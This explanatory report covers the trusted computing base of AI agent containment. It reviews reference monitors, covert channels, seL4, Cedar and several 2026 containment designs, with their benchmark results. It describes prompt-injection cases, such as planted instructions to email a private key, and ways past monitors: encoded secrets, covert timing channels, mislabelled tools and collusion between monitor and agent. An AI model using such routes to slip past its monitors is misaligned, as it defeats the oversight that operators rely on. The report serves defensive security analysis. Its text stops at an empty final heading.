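# What AI Agent Containment Has to Trust: The Trusted Computing Base and Its Providers

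## What a trusted computing base is and what it contains in an agent deployment

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is everything its security depends on: hardware, software, settings, and the people and organisations that run them. If part of the base fails or an attacker takes it over, the system's protection may fail too, while parts outside the base can misbehave without causing that failure. Engineers working on American military computers were using the term by 1979. In 2026 it appears in many designs for running AI agents, which are AI models that take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions.

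Containing an agent means limiting what it can read, change and reach, so that it cannot do serious harm even when it makes mistakes, follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a document, or pursues aims nobody gave it. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work for containment to hold. In a commercial deployment it includes many things, from the processor to the cloud company's staff.

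### The Orange Book

The usual definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which the department first issued in 1983 and revised in 1985. The standard graded computer systems so that officials buying them for classified work could judge how far to rely on them. Its glossary defines the base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system". That includes the hardware, software and firmware (low-level code that ships inside a device and starts it up) that together enforce a security policy, the set of rules an organisation wants the system to uphold. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines the term in almost the same words.

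The Orange Book also defines where the base ends, requiring engineers to build the system so that whatever they leave out "need not be trusted to maintain protection". Leaving a component out is therefore a claim that protection does not depend on it, and that claim can be false. *AGATE* (2026) describes a system for intercepting an agent's tool calls, whose base includes the parts of the host machine that intercept the calls, deliver genuine approvals and guard the stored policy. The paper adds that excluding the rest of the surrounding software from the base does not remove the system's dependence on it.

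Confidence in a trusted computing base falls as the base grows. The Department of Defense wanted the base to be as simple as its functions allow. When designers added security to an existing system, the department expected the base to include much of the system. It put such systems in the lower evaluation classes because anything so complex can't be tested exhaustively. Most agent deployments are probably of this kind, because companies assemble them from services that other firms designed for other purposes.

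Under the 1985 definition, the base can enforce a policy only if administrators enter the right settings, such as a user's clearance. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the changes between the two editions, shows that the revision also added a sentence allowing the base to consist of several components that enforce one policy together. Both points apply to a system spread across several companies. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, Ross Anderson lists six meanings of "system", from a single product to the product plus its infrastructure, applications, staff, management and customers. Vendors tend to mean the first and businesses the last, and he counts neglect of the human components among the largest causes of security failure. On his wider reading, the base includes administrators and cloud companies as well as chips.

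### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson illustrates the difference with a National Security Agency employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but not trustworthy.

Sources differ on what "trusted" means. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) called a system trusted when people believe it to be secure, and NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) likewise treats trust as a belief, which people may hold whether or not the object deserves it. Defining trust as dependence is more useful for working out what a containment scheme relies on, because a company can depend on firmware it has never heard of. The sources agree more closely on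 trustworthiness. NIST describes it as something an entity demonstrates through evidence, and warns that trust granted without that evidence contributes significantly to risk.

### The parts of an agent deployment

The runtime is the software that executes an agent's commands, usually a container or virtual machine together with the program that drives it. Within the runtime, an isolation layer separates the agent's environment, called a sandbox, from the host machine and from other workloads. A policy engine allows or blocks requested actions according to fixed rules. For instance, it might let the agent edit files in one folder but refuse it access to a customer database.

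Fixed rules cannot cover every case, so many deployments add a monitor, a model or program that reads the agent's actions and flags or blocks suspicious ones. Monitors are central to AI control, a research field whose name the nonprofit Redwood Research coined in December 2023. In an explainer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the field's aim as getting useful work out of agents even when they intentionally try to misbehave. A control evaluation measures how well safeguards would stop such an agent from causing harm.

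AI control researchers and security engineers use the word "trusted" differently. Control researchers call a model "trusted" when they are confident that it is not working toward unintended goals, and such a model is typically older and less capable. An "untrusted" model is a newer, more capable one that might be deliberately subversive. CSET describes protocols in which an untrusted model monitors the agent, with extra measures to stop it colluding with the agent. A security engineer would still call that monitor a trusted component because the containment depends on it, even without good evidence that it is trustworthy.

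### A coding agent on a rented cloud

Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs. An engineer assigns it a bug report. A driving program, running on machines that the company rents from a cloud provider, sends the report and the relevant source files to a hosted model, which a separate model provider runs on its own computers. The model returns a proposed command, and the policy engine checks it against its rules. If the rules permit the command, it runs in a sandbox with no general internet access. When the code needs an outside library, the sandbox fetches it from a package mirror, a company server that holds copies of approved open source packages.

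The driving program writes every command and result to a log store. A second, older model from the same model provider acts as the monitor. It reads the log as it grows and can pause the task. When the agent finishes, a human reviewer reads the proposed change. If the reviewer approves it, a build pipeline turns the new source code into a running program.

The table goes through this deployment from the chip up to the reviewer.

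| Component | Who runs it | What it must do correctly | What is lost if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, memory and other chips | Chip makers design them; the cloud provider owns them | Execute instructions as documented and keep programs' memory apart | Every protection that runs on the machine |
| Firmware | Hardware makers write it; the cloud provider installs and updates it | Start the machine with the intended software | Control of the machine before other safeguards load |
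| Host operating system and hypervisor (software that divides one machine into several virtual ones) | Cloud provider | Keep virtual machines apart from each other and from the host | The wall around the sandbox, and any data or keys in memory |
| Management plane (the provider's administrative systems) | Cloud provider, on orders from the company's administrators | Create machines and grant permissions only on genuine orders | Disks, networks and permissions; an intruder can copy or replace whole machines |
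| Network rules | The company writes them; the cloud provider enforces them | Let the sandbox reach the package mirror and little else | The limit on where the agent can send data |
| Identity system | Cloud provider or a specialist firm | Establish which person or program is making a request | The difference between an agent, a reviewer and an administrator |
| Secrets store | Cloud provider; the company sets access | Release each password or key only to the program entitled to it | Whatever the keys open, including the code repository |
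| Sandbox and driving program | The company, on rented machines | Confine the agent's commands and send each request to the policy engine | Confinement, and the guarantee that checks happen at all |
| Package mirror | The company | Serve unaltered copies of approved libraries | The integrity of code in the sandbox and perhaps in the product |
| Agent's model | Model provider | Run the model the company chose and keep its prompts private | Source code in the prompts, and the choice of the agent's next action |
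| Policy engine | The company | Refuse every request that the rules forbid | The ban on forbidden actions |
| Monitor | The model provider runs the model; the company writes its instructions | Flag harmful actions that the rules permit | Warning of harm that no fixed rule describes |
| Log store | The cloud provider runs the storage; the company sets access | Keep every entry, unaltered | The record, and the monitor's view of the agent |
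| Build pipeline | The company, often on a hosted service | Turn reviewed source code into programs without altering it | The match between what reviewers read and what runs |
| Configuration | The company's engineers | Express the rules that the company intended | The policy itself, even if all the software works |
| Administrators | The company and each provider | Use their powers only for authorised work | Anything their accounts can change |
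| Human reviewers | The company | Understand a change before approving it | The last check before code enters the product |

The company runs the policy engine, the mirror and the sandbox itself, but all three depend on the cloud provider because they run on its machines. Someone who controls the hypervisor could rewrite even a flawless policy engine in memory. The agent and its monitor also share a model provider, so a single intrusion there could affect both.

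### The components that are easy to forget

Diagrams of agent systems usually show the model, the tools and the sandbox, but several of the other rows matter as much, including the identity system. By the Orange Book's reasoning, a system cannot apply an access policy unless it can establish who is asking. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to other agents, accordingly includes the identity provider in its trusted computing base, along with the components that decide and enforce policy, the signed configuration, the approval service and the audit store. The paper's guarantees assume that an attacker cannot compromise this infrastructure. That is a normal way to define a threat model, but it leaves open whether a given company's identity provider merits the assumption.

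The secrets store holds the credentials that let programs act on other systems. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of security in agent systems, includes secret storage and credential issuance in the base. In the coding example, an agent that obtains the repository's administrator key can bypass the reviewer.

The build pipeline is harder to notice because it acts before anything runs. The Department of Defense asked for "life-cycle assurance", which includes protecting hardware and software from unauthorised changes during development and re-evaluating them after any change that could affect their protections. In the example, the pipeline builds the company's product and very likely the policy engine too. If someone tampered with the pipeline, it could produce a compromised policy engine even though the engine's source code shows no sign of tampering.

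In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson defines the trusted computing base as hardware, software and "setup information", which includes the list of installed programs, the database of users and privileges, the lists of trusted machines and the access controls on every file and service. Developers write code once, but each installation needs its own setup, usually done by less skilled people working from poor documentation, so he thinks we should expect it to be wrong most of the time. He also notes that people with too little access complain at once because they cannot work, while too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. The same should hold for agents. An engineer whose agent cannot install a library will soon ask for wider permissions, but nobody is likely to report a permission the agent never uses.

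The trusted computing base also includes the layers that a design inherits. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime that grants agents narrow, explicit permissions, gives an unusually full list of them: the host operating system, the Python interpreter, the storage system, and the human operator at the moment of approving an action. The paper says that the runtime does not supply a kernel, a hypervisor or a verified sandbox, and that some tool plug-ins run as ordinary programs under the host's own account. A company that installs such a plug-in adds the plug-in's developer to its trusted computing base, even if its system diagram doesn't show this.

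### How the base changes with the goal

What belongs in the trusted computing base depends on what the system must protect. The National Research Council compares security with legality. A system is secure only relative to a particular specification, just as an action may be lawful in Britain and unlawful in the United States. In Lampson's example, an office network's only policy is that its machines may browse the web and use no other internet service, so the base is just the firewall and its settings. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the base also includes the browser and the settings that disable downloads.

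Lampson sorts security goals into secrecy, integrity (control over how information changes and how people use resources), availability and accountability. For the coding agent, these mean keeping data secret, blocking harmful actions, keeping the service running and keeping an accurate record. Availability has the least to do with containment, except when the monitor goes offline. If the agent kept working then, it would be running without that safeguard, so the driving program has to stop the agent whenever the monitor does not respond.

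**Keeping data secret.** The trusted computing base includes the model provider, because each prompt carries the company's source code to the provider's machines. It also includes the log store, which accumulates copies of whatever the agent has read. The reviewer at the end of the process contributes almost nothing, because any leak will already have happened and, as Lampson says of backups, undoing the damage does not help with secrecy.

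A published design can depend on the model provider without listing it in the trusted computing base. *Kairos* (2026), which checks an agent's effects as they cross the boundary of its environment, assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial and defines the base as the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. But to support hosted models, it treats the channel to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. By the Orange Book's test, the provider is therefore part of the base, because its collusion would give the agent a way out that the boundary checks do not cover.

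When the goal is to block harmful actions, the trusted computing base can exclude the agent's model. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, leave the model outside the base and treat its output as a proposal that must pass deterministic checks before it takes effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a base of five parts: a parser, a policy engine, a component that tracks information flow, the adapters that connect tools, and an audit log. Developers must write all five without any dependence on language models. The paper argues that privileged actions still have to pass the fixed checks even if hostile text has completely taken over the planning model.

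Dehghantanha and Homayoun nominally disagree, because they place the model's weights and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) inside the base. But they also describe the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation. Either treatment can be right, depending on the deployment. If a company relies on the model's training to make it refuse harmful requests, the model is part of its base. The model is outside the base only if the company would be safe whatever the model proposed, and probably few companies have that protection against every kind of harm.

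Monitors raise the same difficulty more sharply. *AgentKernel* (2026) includes two language-model classifiers in its base, one that filters the content reaching the agent and one that judges the agent's actions. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet characterised how well these classifiers withstand attack in this role, calls the combined base large, and asks whether fixed checks could replace the second classifier. Sharma and Shah leave classifiers out of the base because, they argue, determinism applies to what the system does with a classifier's verdict, not to the classifier itself. But the system still seems to depend on the classifier. If a classifier wrongly labels a customer record harmless and the policy engine therefore releases it, the policy has failed even though every fixed rule worked. *AgentKernel*'s approach of counting classifiers in the base is better. In the coding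 example, the monitor and the log store it reads from are both in the base for any harm that the rules permit.

*Right to History* (2026) describes a system built to keep an honest record of an agent's behaviour. The design trusts that record but not the behaviour itself. Its trusted core keeps the event log as a Merkle tree, which links digital fingerprints so that altering an old entry changes the fingerprint of the whole log. The core also includes a component that produces proofs for auditors. The design trusts the processor and the storage, and it assumes that the core's own code is correct, leaving machine-checked verification for later.

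For the company, the base for this goal includes the driving program that writes the entries, the log store, the identity system that attaches the right name to each entry, and any administrator who can delete entries. The policy engine's decisions hardly matter here, because an accurate log will show any action the engine wrongly allows. The log store matters little to the fixed rules, which would still block forbidden commands with the log switched off. The top four rows of the table, from the chips to the management plane, are in the base for all three goals, and the company runs none of them.

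### Evidence that can justify trust

Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, asks that a trustworthy system come with "some compelling basis" for believing that it does what users expect and nothing else. For an agent deployment, that basis has to come from several sources. A mathematical proof can show that a policy engine matches its specification, and outsiders can search public source code for flaws, but neither shows which program a provider is running. Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the software it has loaded, is meant to show this. Evidence about a provider's staff and procedures comes mostly from the provider's own account, which is informative but self-interested, and from incident reports, which identify components that did fail. Market data can indicate how many other deployments would fail along with a provider, but not whether the provider is trustworthy.

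## Design arguments and proofs about enforcement

Designers usually argue that a containment scheme works because a piece of software stands between the agent and whatever it could damage, and nothing gets past that software unless the policy allows it. Computer scientists worked out what such an argument needs in the early 1970s, and also found a kind of leak that it does not cover.

### The reference monitor

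In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write and run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out a panel's conclusions on how to do this safely when one of the users is malicious. The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

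- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

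Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write data, and most of the supervisor ran with that restriction switched off, so the check was not always in force. If the supervisor itself is counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

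Anderson considered such break-in tests weak evidence of security. Every known team that had tried to break into a system had succeeded, but he thought a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. The same caution applies to the benchmarks researchers now use to test agent defences. He also listed the conditions a reference monitor depends on: correct identification of users, physical protection, secure communication lines and working hardware. In the coding-agent example, the cloud provider supplies most of these.

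### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked whether a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Access checks do not ensure this, because the program needs the data to do its job. A leak is also harder to notice than wrong output because it usually leaves no sign.

The program might write the data to a file that the program's owner can read, or send the owner a message. Lampson also gives less obvious examples, such as encoding data in the bill for the program's services. On a system that stops two programs from opening a file at once, the program could open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that a program running alongside can detect the changes in speed. Lampson used the term covert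 channel for a route like this last one, which nobody built to carry information at all. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the program's effect on the machine is not zero.

A totally isolated program could not leak anything, but it also could not call the operating system. Lampson therefore let a confined program call other programs if they were confined too, or if the customer trusted them. Nobody can confine the operating system's supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and it is trustworthy only if it blocks every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking the known ones can also reduce performance, since the supervisor may have to slow the program down or create spurious disk activity to hide the signal. An option with less overhead is to limit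 how much information a channel can carry and accept the remaining leak.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from the research institute SRI, adds that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Fixing bugs therefore does not remove such channels, and a proof that software meets its specification does not rule them out unless the specification describes them. The coding agent has no general internet access, but it fetches libraries from the package mirror, and its choice and timing of requests could carry information to anyone watching. Covert channels matter much less when the aim is to stop an agent deleting a database. When the aim is secrecy, designers can promise only that no data leaves the sandbox through the channels they thought of.

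### Four agent designs from 2026

Four papers published between February and October 2026 apply the reference monitor to agents. They differ mainly in what the monitor checks.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* describes Trinity, a design in which the model can only propose actions from a finite list. A fixed function, σ, takes the proposed action, its parameters and the context (such as who is asking and how sensitive the data is) and returns "allow" or "deny". A trusted adapter then turns each allowed proposal into a real tool call. Suppose a PDF contains hidden instructions to email a private key to an attacker. The model may well propose the email, but σ denies it because the key carries a "confidential" label that nobody has removed.

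The paper states a theorem that if σ is deterministic, works without a language model and checks every action, then no output from the model can cause an action that σ denies. The theorem follows almost directly from its premises, so the hard part is making them true. The paper proposes targets for an implementation, including zero forbidden tool calls and a median decision time below 50 milliseconds, but reports no measurements.

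Sharma and Shah propose a broader control layer on top of Linux or Windows, and they are more explicit about how Anderson's second requirement could fail. If the layer runs as ordinary software, an agent that can reach a tool or the network directly will bypass it. They want the operating system and network controls to force all tool traffic through the layer, and the system to refuse actions whenever the policy engine or the audit log is unavailable. Their design also comes without measurements, and they leave formal verification of the enforcement path as an open problem.

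*Bounded Agents* deals with harmful combinations of permitted actions. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to send external email, but doing both in one session could leak the documents. A software monitor outside the model keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. The main theorem assumes that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one pair of action types on a prohibited list. Under that assumption, no sequence of admitted actions can produce any of those outcomes, because the monitor would refuse the second action in the pair. The proof also needs the monitor to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each pass the check before the other's action entered the history.

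The paper tests this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model were already fully compromised, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model falls for an attack. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of agents working among planted instructions, attacks that try to send data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the defence, depending on the task domain, and never with it. In a separate test, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell with the defence by 8.6 percentage points when human approvals were simulated, and by 13.9 points without them.

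| Design | Inside the trusted computing base | Outside it | Attacks excluded by assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity (February) | Action parser, policy engine, information-flow checker, tool adapters, audit log | The language model and any learned filter | Attacks on the control software or the machine beneath it (the attacker can only plant untrusted input); harm through permitted actions |
| Sharma and Shah (June) | Policy engine, permission checks, mediation layer, sandbox controls, audit system, state management | Language models, retrieval models, summarisers, classifiers | None explicitly. They list compromise of the control layer as a threat, but every guarantee depends on that layer working |
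| *Bounded Agents* (August) | Identity provider, decision and enforcement points, signed configuration, approval service, audit store | Model outputs, retrieved documents, tool outputs, messages from sub-agents | Compromise of the enforcement infrastructure or its keys; forged signatures; attacks that span several sessions |
| *Kairos* (October) | Isolation layer, monitor, host | The agent with its model, tools and memory; the "oracle" that settles doubtful cases | Escape from the isolation layer, covert channels, loss of service, harm from the agent's reply alone, a model provider that colludes with the attacker |

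All four designs rely on the platform underneath the monitor, and none of them estimates how likely a compromise of that platform is.

### How Kairos works

Designs that check tool calls can miss what happens inside a script that the agent writes and runs, unless they forbid free-form scripts, as Trinity does. *Kairos* avoids this problem by running the whole agent in a small virtual machine and checking whatever crosses the machine's boundary. Tool calls and the agent's own scripts look the same there, because both end up as file operations or network requests. This also lets the monitor work with commercial agents whose code only the vendor can inspect or change.

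The argument that the agent cannot bypass the monitor depends on three assumptions. The monitored channels must be the only ones leading out of the virtual machine, the host and the monitor must work correctly, and the model provider must not collude with the attacker. The last assumption is necessary because the prototype decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always lets it through. A company could drop this assumption by running the model inside the isolated environment.

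Given these assumptions, *Kairos* offers three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is actively hostile:

1. Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The paper calls this confinement. Confinement does not cover whether the monitor releases the right things, which the paper treats separately as authorisation. The company writes an authorisation policy naming the sources it trusts, the data it considers sensitive and the parties that may receive it. The monitor refuses an effect if an explicit rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that steer it (a recipient, a destination or a command) come from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to have the data. It defers everything else to a decision oracle, which can be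 a person, another policy engine or, as in the tests, a language model.

Deferral is the main novelty. Suppose an agent setting up a code repository reads online instructions to install a hook, a script that runs on every commit. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break normal work, but this one might be malicious. *Kairos* writes the hook to a staging copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the request, and the oracle discards the hook based on this evidence. The monitor can also hold back a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply, but if the agent needs the real reply, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

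The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo and two benchmarks derived from it. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its planted instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, undefended | With Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | With Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
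| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The paper scores each defence by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. On AgentDojo, *Kairos* completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks and 2.7% of attacks succeeded, for a score of 82.8. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's program before it reads any untrusted content, let only 0.2% of attacks succeed but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, for a score of 37.9. Deferral most clearly reduced task completion on AgentDyn. During attacks there, agents completed 37.1% of the user's tasks, compared with 55.5% with no defence, because later steps often depended on effects that the monitor was still holding.

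The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

The attack figures measure authorisation. They don't test confinement, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and there was no virtual machine boundary for effects to cross. The researchers instead used an adapter to pass the simulated tool calls to the policy and the oracle. The case for confinement therefore still depends on the design argument. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

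The authorisation results also assume that the agent may obey planted instructions but doesn't deliberately disguise data. *Kairos* recognises a value by comparing text, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. An agent that encoded a secret first could get it past the check for sensitive data and send it to any destination the policy trusts. The paper acknowledges that only confinement holds against an agent that disguises data. AI control researchers worry about this kind of agent. For them, Kairos provides a checkpoint that the agent can't avoid and a complete record of its effects, but no measurement of how well the checkpoint would work against such an agent.

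### What a conditional guarantee is worth

All four designs guarantee that the policy holds, provided the trusted computing base is correct. If it is not, the argument gives no reason to expect even partial protection.

*Kairos* argues that it meets the second of Anderson's three requirements because of where it places the monitor, but it only assumes that it meets the other two. The prototype depends on a hypervisor, Linux file-system features and an off-the-shelf web proxy, so the code that has to be correct is probably much larger than the GCOS III supervisor, which Anderson thought too big to check. The reference implementation of *Bounded Agents* is only about 2,500 lines of Python, but its speed measurements come from a Windows 11 machine, and a fault in Windows or the Python interpreter could defeat it just as a fault in its own code could.

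The design arguments are still useful because they let a company worry about a known set of components instead of everything the agent's model might do. Nobody can list everything the model might do. But the evidence that those components work has to come from somewhere else.

### Fixed rules or learned monitors

Researchers disagree about whether a learned monitor can belong in the trusted computing base at all.

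*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* makes the most developed case against relying on a model to tell commands from data. A language model receives its operator's instructions and an attacker's text in one stream of tokens, and an attacker can imitate any marker that separates them. A processor, by comparison, checks a permission stored elsewhere to determine whether it may execute the contents of memory. The paper argues that any classifier that tells commands from data by their content must have some input that fools it, and that this applies equally to a "guardian" model reading the same text. It adds that even a 5% success rate for attacks is too high if one success can expose credentials.

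The paper's proof is only a sketch, and it shows that a fooling input exists but not how hard it is to find. Even so, the results for *Kairos* are consistent with the argument. The rewritten attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on a document. The oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's, which is the confusion the argument predicts.

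There is also good evidence that fixed rules miss harms they do not describe. On the InjecAgent benchmark, *Bounded Agents* blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that tried to do direct harm. Each attack that got through was a single action of a type the agent had permission to take, and only its details made it harmful. Sharma and Shah accept that an agent could also do damage gradually, for instance by weakening a configuration through a series of permitted changes, and that detecting this may require classifiers outside their deterministic core. The Trinity paper also concedes that its gate won't stop a user with permission to send email from sending a harmful message.

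Companies could respond by making the rules stricter, but this can make agents much less useful. In *Kairos*, refusing every effect that the policy could not verify left attack success on AgentDojo about the same but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85.1% to 42.7%. A company whose agent completes half as many tasks will probably loosen the rules again.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the policy is specific. A deterministic engine can enforce a rule that the agent must never call the payments system, and letting a language model make exceptions would only weaken enforcement. But nobody knows how to write a rule that stops the agent from planting subtle flaws in the code it writes. A monitor or a human reviewer has to judge the code, which makes them part of the trusted computing base. The monitor can't meet Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can analyse a large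 neural network completely, so the company has to trust it based on measured error rates, which are weaker evidence.

The monitor's authority therefore matters more than whether it counts as part of the base. A monitor that can only add refusals cannot weaken the fixed rules. The oracle in *Kairos* has more power, since it can release effects that a strict policy would block. But it receives only the cases that the rules leave open, it cannot overturn a refusal, and the system treats a failed or garbled answer as a refusal. In the AgentDojo tests, the rules released 83% of effects in ordinary runs without consulting the oracle. The paper rightly keeps the oracle out of the base for confinement, because the three guarantees hold whatever the oracle decides. The oracle does belong in the base for authorisation, since a wrong release breaks the policy.

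### A kernel with a machine-checked proof

For the deterministic parts of the base, engineers can sometimes do better than testing. Anderson wanted a proof that the model of a secure system is secure, followed by a demonstration that the working system matches the model. The best-known attempt to do this for an operating system is seL4, a microkernel developed by the Trustworthy Systems research group, now at UNSW Sydney. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible by moving file systems, device drivers and networking into ordinary programs, which it isolates from each other.

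In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the kernel's current size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. A rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines, so a mainstream system would contain thousands of faults even if code has improved since engineers came up with that figure. Small size also makes the proof easier, because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

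According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code when the team first completed the proof in 2009, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, written by hand and checked by computer. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years and says the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

The central theorem is that the C code does what the specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common faults, including crashes and out-of-bounds array reads. Further proofs show that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability in a precise formal sense. Heiser concludes that verification takes the kernel out of the trusted computing base. In this report's terms, the kernel stays in the base because everything running on it would still fail if the kernel failed, but the proof gives a very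 good reason to think it trustworthy.

The original verification paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were all correct. The team has since removed the compiler from that list on some processor architectures, using tools that prove that the finished binary behaves as the C code should. This also protects against a compiler that someone has sabotaged. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the assumptions that remain:

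- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware, are outside the proof.
- **Boot code.** The proof starts once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines.
- **Hardware.** The processor must behave as its formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Devices with direct memory access.** The proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved, because one that misbehaved could overwrite the kernel. Network cards and GPUs usually have this kind of access.
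- **Hidden channels.** The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The team says outright that this is false, since the model leaves out timing.

The last assumption concerns the same problem Lampson described more than fifty years ago, which remains even in a system built with unusual care. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work to prove that the kernel can block timing channels.

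A more immediate limitation for agent containment is that the current proof covers only a single processor core, as Heiser notes, while cloud servers have many. The kernel also comes with no file system, network support or device drivers, and he says few people have the expertise to build a good system on it. It runs in military drones and in electric cars from the manufacturer NIO, where the software does a fixed job. Running agents for many customers would be a much bigger step. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited attendees to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. By Anderson's standard, that result adds little evidence of security, and the proof is much stronger evidence.

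### Cedar, a policy engine with proofs

Cedar is an open source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing rules about who may do what. An application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which evaluates the relevant rules and returns "allow" or "deny". AWS now uses Cedar for agents, and a 2026 post on its security blog describes a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every tool call that no Cedar rule permits.

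*How We Built Cedar* (2024) places the engine in the application's trusted computing base and explains how the developers gained confidence in it. They first wrote a simple model of each main component in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved properties of the model. They wrote the production code separately, in the programming language Rust, and checked that it gave the same answers as the model on large numbers of randomly generated inputs.

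Cedar's developers found and fixed four bugs while proving the soundness of its policy validator, which catches mistakes in rules before anyone uses them. But they rely on testing to show that the running code matches the model, whereas seL4 has a proof. Random tests could miss a rare input on which the code and the model disagree. Testing seems a reasonable compromise for commercial software that changes often, and Cedar still offers far more assurance than most policy engines.

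Cedar evaluates each request without considering what happened before. This makes its rules easier to analyse, but they cannot, for example, forbid an agent to send email after reading customer records. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS had released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can take an agent's earlier actions into account. This lets a deterministic engine cover some of the harmful combinations that worried Sharma and Shah. The engine's decisions then depend on the record of past actions, so whatever keeps that record becomes part of the trusted computing base.

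### Why the policy can still be wrong

Even a perfect engine will enforce a bad policy. Trustworthy Systems compares a proof to a contract in which the customer may have written something they did not mean or left out something they needed. Heiser adds that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal and a proof can only deal with formal statements.

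Suppose the software company's policy lets the coding agent edit any file in the repository, and the repository also holds the build pipeline's settings. The engine would correctly allow the agent to change those settings, and the agent could then alter what the company ships without touching the product's source code. No proof about the engine would reveal the mistake, because the engine applied the policy as written.

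Automated analysis can catch some errors of this kind. *Cedar* (2024) describes a translation of policies into formal logic that lets engineers check, for instance, that a reorganised set of rules grants the same permissions as the old one. Engineers could presumably also use it to check whether any rule lets the agent change the pipeline settings, but they would have to think of checking for that.

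*Bounded Agents* shows how much a small omission can weaken enforcement. With the full list of prohibited pairs, none of InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks succeeded. Removing a single pair let 39.9% of them succeed. The theorem was still true, but it assumes a complete list, which the monitor no longer had. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through even though the list included the rule that would have stopped them. The monitor didn't apply it because two kinds of tool that export data were labeled "write" instead of "send externally".

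Labels and rules like these come from people, or increasingly from software that interprets people's requests. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers can write policies for agents in Cedar or as natural language prompts. Prompts will help people who would otherwise write no policy. But a developer who can't read Cedar can't easily check whether the resulting rule means what they asked for, and the proofs about Cedar's engine don't help with that.

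## What open source code lets an outsider verify

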